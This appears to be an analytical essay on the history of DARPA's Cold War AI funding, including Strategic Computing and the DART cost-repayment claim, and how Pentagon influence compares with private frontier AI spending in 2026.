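Robert Kahn, who had run IPTO since 1979, hoped to use the program to rebuild university research and then move its results into industry, while Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted military applications that would drive the research and that he could sell to Congress. The resulting plan had three showpieces: a robotic vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and a battle management system for the Navy. Peter Denning, a former president of the main American society for computer scientists, thought DARPA really wanted to rebuild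 academic computing and used the military systems to win support.

DARPA tried to advance every necessary technology at once. The Army's vehicle, for example, had to interpret camera images quickly enough to steer. That required better vision software, which needed faster computers and better chips. A delay in any one of these could therefore hold back the whole project.

About 60 percent of the money went to industry. Of the 30 prime contractors for software and AI, more than 20 were established defense companies. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The Pentagon supplied about 84 percent in both years. Over the same period, the share for applied research rose from 58 to 69 percent.

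Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, though it had some "remarkable technological successes". Contractors struggled to reach the milestones for the three applications, either because the AI was too weak or because they couldn't fit it into a larger system. Companies that sold special computers for AI did well for a few years, until customers switched to cheaper general-purpose workstations. DARPA's managers kept the parts that worked, especially computers with many processors running in parallel, and turned to problems such as weather prediction under the name "high performance computing".

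Some of the research ambitions survived the program. Waltz reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that a later DARPA-funded system at Carnegie Mellon steered a van for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles from Washington to San Diego. DARPA also resumed its speech research in 1984, which led to Dragon's first contract. These results are much closer to what Kahn wanted from the program than to the three weapons-related systems that Cooper used to sell it.

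The program's planners also failed to foresee that companies competing to sell personal computers would eventually spend far more on research and development than Strategic Computing's billion dollars. Apple had introduced the Apple II in 1977, and IBM followed with its personal computer in 1981, but Roland and Shiman point out that Kahn and most of his colleagues missed the importance of these machines.

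### Did DART repay DARPA's AI spending?

DARPA's supporters often cite the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) as proof that the agency's AI research paid for itself. Military planners used DART to schedule the movement of troops and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia before the 1991 Gulf War. If a ship broke down, for example, they had to find out which units would arrive late and whether aircraft could carry the most urgent cargo. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), which employees of three contractors wrote for DARPA, documents the finished system.

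The claim that DART justified DARPA's entire investment in AI seems to begin with Victor Reis, the agency's director during the Gulf War. *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (Grosz and Davis, 1994) says in a footnote that Reis was "quoted as saying" this, but doesn't say where. The report argued for more AI research, which its readers at the agency would have to fund.

Other writers turned "justified" into a more specific claim about money and then enlarged it. In August 1994 the Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* stated that DART had "reportedly more than offset" 30 years of the agency's AI spending. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited that assessment but extended the repayment to all US government investment in AI over the period. Waltz attributed the original version to DARPA. None of these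 accounts includes a calculation.

A rough one is possible. The National Research Council's tables put DARPA's AI funding for 1984 to 1988 alone at $735 million. According to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*, a typical flight carrying troops and cargo to the Gulf cost $280,000. To repay just those five years through cheaper flights, DART would have had to save:

$735 million ÷ $280,000 = about 2,600 flights

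The whole airlift, including the return home, took slightly more than 25,000 flights, so DART would have had to eliminate the need for about another 2,500. That is hard to believe, especially since the airlift's managers scheduled it with a different system, ADANS, which they built with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. DART could also have saved money on ships, or shortened a dangerous period when few American troops were in place. Shortening that period might have been worth a great deal, but nobody has estimated its value.

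DART was the first demonstration system from a planning program that DARPA and an Air Force laboratory ran from 1989 to 1998. Tate puts the program's cost at $66 million, the price of about 240 flights, or less than 1 percent of the airlift. DART may well have saved that much, which would have repaid the planning program but not three decades of work on robots, speech and theorem proving.

### The two eras compared

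The US government remained the main funder of AI research long after its share of funding for computer research as a whole had shrunk. Roland and Shiman estimate that by 1979 it paid for only about 15 percent of US computer research. Yet between 1989 and 1994 it still paid for 75 percent of the roughly $200 million a year that the Commerce Department counted as AI research. The Pentagon supplied more than 80 percent of that federal money, or about 62 percent of the total. Research inside large companies could have added another $50 million to $100 million a year. If the Commerce Department's total excluded all of this corporate research, the Pentagon's share was still between 42 and 50 percent.

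| | Cold War AI research, from 1962 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government share of spending | Most AI research, even in the early 1990s | At most 0.25% of a developer's yearly spending under the 2025 Pentagon agreements |
| Who bore the risk | ARPA, which paid before anyone knew whether an idea would work | Investors, who pay to train a model before the Pentagon buys it |
| Who owned the machines | Mostly universities, using government money | Developers and cloud companies |
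| Who chose the research questions | Professors at first, then increasingly DARPA's managers | Developers, with Pentagon influence on military versions |
| How results spread | Publications, graduates and new companies | Commercial products, some openly released weights and staff who change jobs |
| What happened when funding stopped | SRI's robotics suffered; IBM continued with speech | Anthropic lost its place on military networks and kept growing |

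The sums differ even more than the shares. Project MAC's yearly AI budget was about $8 million in 2026 prices, less than Anthropic spends on compute in two hours at its third-quarter rate. All ten years of Strategic Computing funding would cover less than a month of that spending.

### Where the analogy holds

The closest parallel is that a funder can steer research through tests. From the mid-1980s, DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards tested speech systems annually on the same material. Companies and universities from several countries took part, including some that DARPA didn't fund, and they quickly copied whatever scored best. This sped up progress, but critics thought it also narrowed the range of methods researchers tried. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements allow it to share benchmark datasets with frontier developers, which could have a similar effect on their military models. The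 effect would probably be weaker, because OpenAI does not need Pentagon funding the way a speech laboratory in 1985 might have needed its next DARPA grant.

Officials also cited rivalry with Japan to justify Strategic Computing, much as they now cite rivalry with China to justify military AI. Some researchers objected in both periods. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility campaigned against Strategic Computing, and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the program's robotic vehicle "a sort of traveling free fire zone".

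The old relationship has survived best in university research. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined Defense Department grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023 and described military funding of AI research as "enlistment". Professors' freedom still depends partly on who runs DARPA. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, made many projects conditional on a military service agreeing to pay for later stages. Licklider had not required such agreements.

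### Where it fails

IPTO funded research that was unlikely to get as much money elsewhere. The federal government provided the vast majority of funding for university computing research, and IBM had decided against a broad AI program. Additionality was therefore high, probably close to 1 for much of the university work. By contrast, a frontier developer in 2026 has investors, paying customers and a finished model before it signs a defense contract.

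DARPA's earlier money built laboratories and trained people, but the agency didn't pick out the technique behind today's models and fund it until it worked. ChatGPT and Claude are based on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. The Commerce Department wrote in 1994 that researchers had "long neglected" this approach. Much of DARPA's AI money had gone to programs that followed explicit rules, such as expert systems. The Bakers' method of predicting likely words is closer to today's language models, but it owed a good deal to statisticians and engineers outside AI.

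The Commerce Department also warned that the private sector would "not come close to replacing" the research money lost to defense cuts. The warning reflected its survey of universities and AI companies, which got 75 to 80 percent of their research money from the government and so had an incentive to say this. It may have been right for some years, but it was badly wrong by 2026. Still, private investors entered a field that the government had supported for three decades, and they might have found far fewer researchers to hire if the military had stopped funding it in 1970.

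The results of Cold War AI funding also spread more easily than those of present funding. A Stanford professor with an ARPA grant wanted to publish, and a student could take what she had learned to another university or start a company. A frontier developer keeps many of its methods secret, and when the work is classified, even some of its own staff may not know about it.

### What would restore the Pentagon's old weight

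Matching private spending would be extraordinarily expensive. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet planned about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. For the government to supply even 15 percent of a combined total, the share of computer research it had fallen to by 1979, it would need to spend:

$740 billion × 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = about $131 billion a year

Private spending of about $130 billion is 30 times DARPA's entire 2026 budget. Halving that figure to exclude spending unrelated to AI would still leave $65 billion. SCSP (2024), a think tank that works on technology and national security, put federal spending on AI research at roughly $3 billion a year. A national commission had proposed $32 billion. Even $32 billion would cover only about 80 percent of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate, and civilian agencies would want much of the money for medicine and science.

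The Pentagon's share would also rise if private investors left. But even after a 90 percent cut, the four companies would still spend $74 billion a year, or 17 times DARPA's budget. The Pentagon would become important to the developers only if it increased its spending while others cut theirs, as the Air Force did when it rescued Whirlwind after the Navy lost patience with it.

Legal powers such as the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, could give the government a different kind of influence. An order under the act could give the military control over an existing model. It wouldn't give officials the influence Licklider had over which ideas researchers explored, and it might lead some of the best researchers to work elsewhere.

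The cheapest way for DARPA to regain its Cold War role in AI research would be to find the next field that has no customers. A few million dollars a year could matter a great deal to researchers with an approach to AI that companies think is hopeless, as it did at MIT in the 1960s. DARPA still has program managers who can make such bets, but it would have to let them fund work with no obvious military use, and keep funding it for perhaps ten or twenty years. Once an idea looked promising, a frontier developer could also hire the whole research team, which is competition that Licklider never faced.
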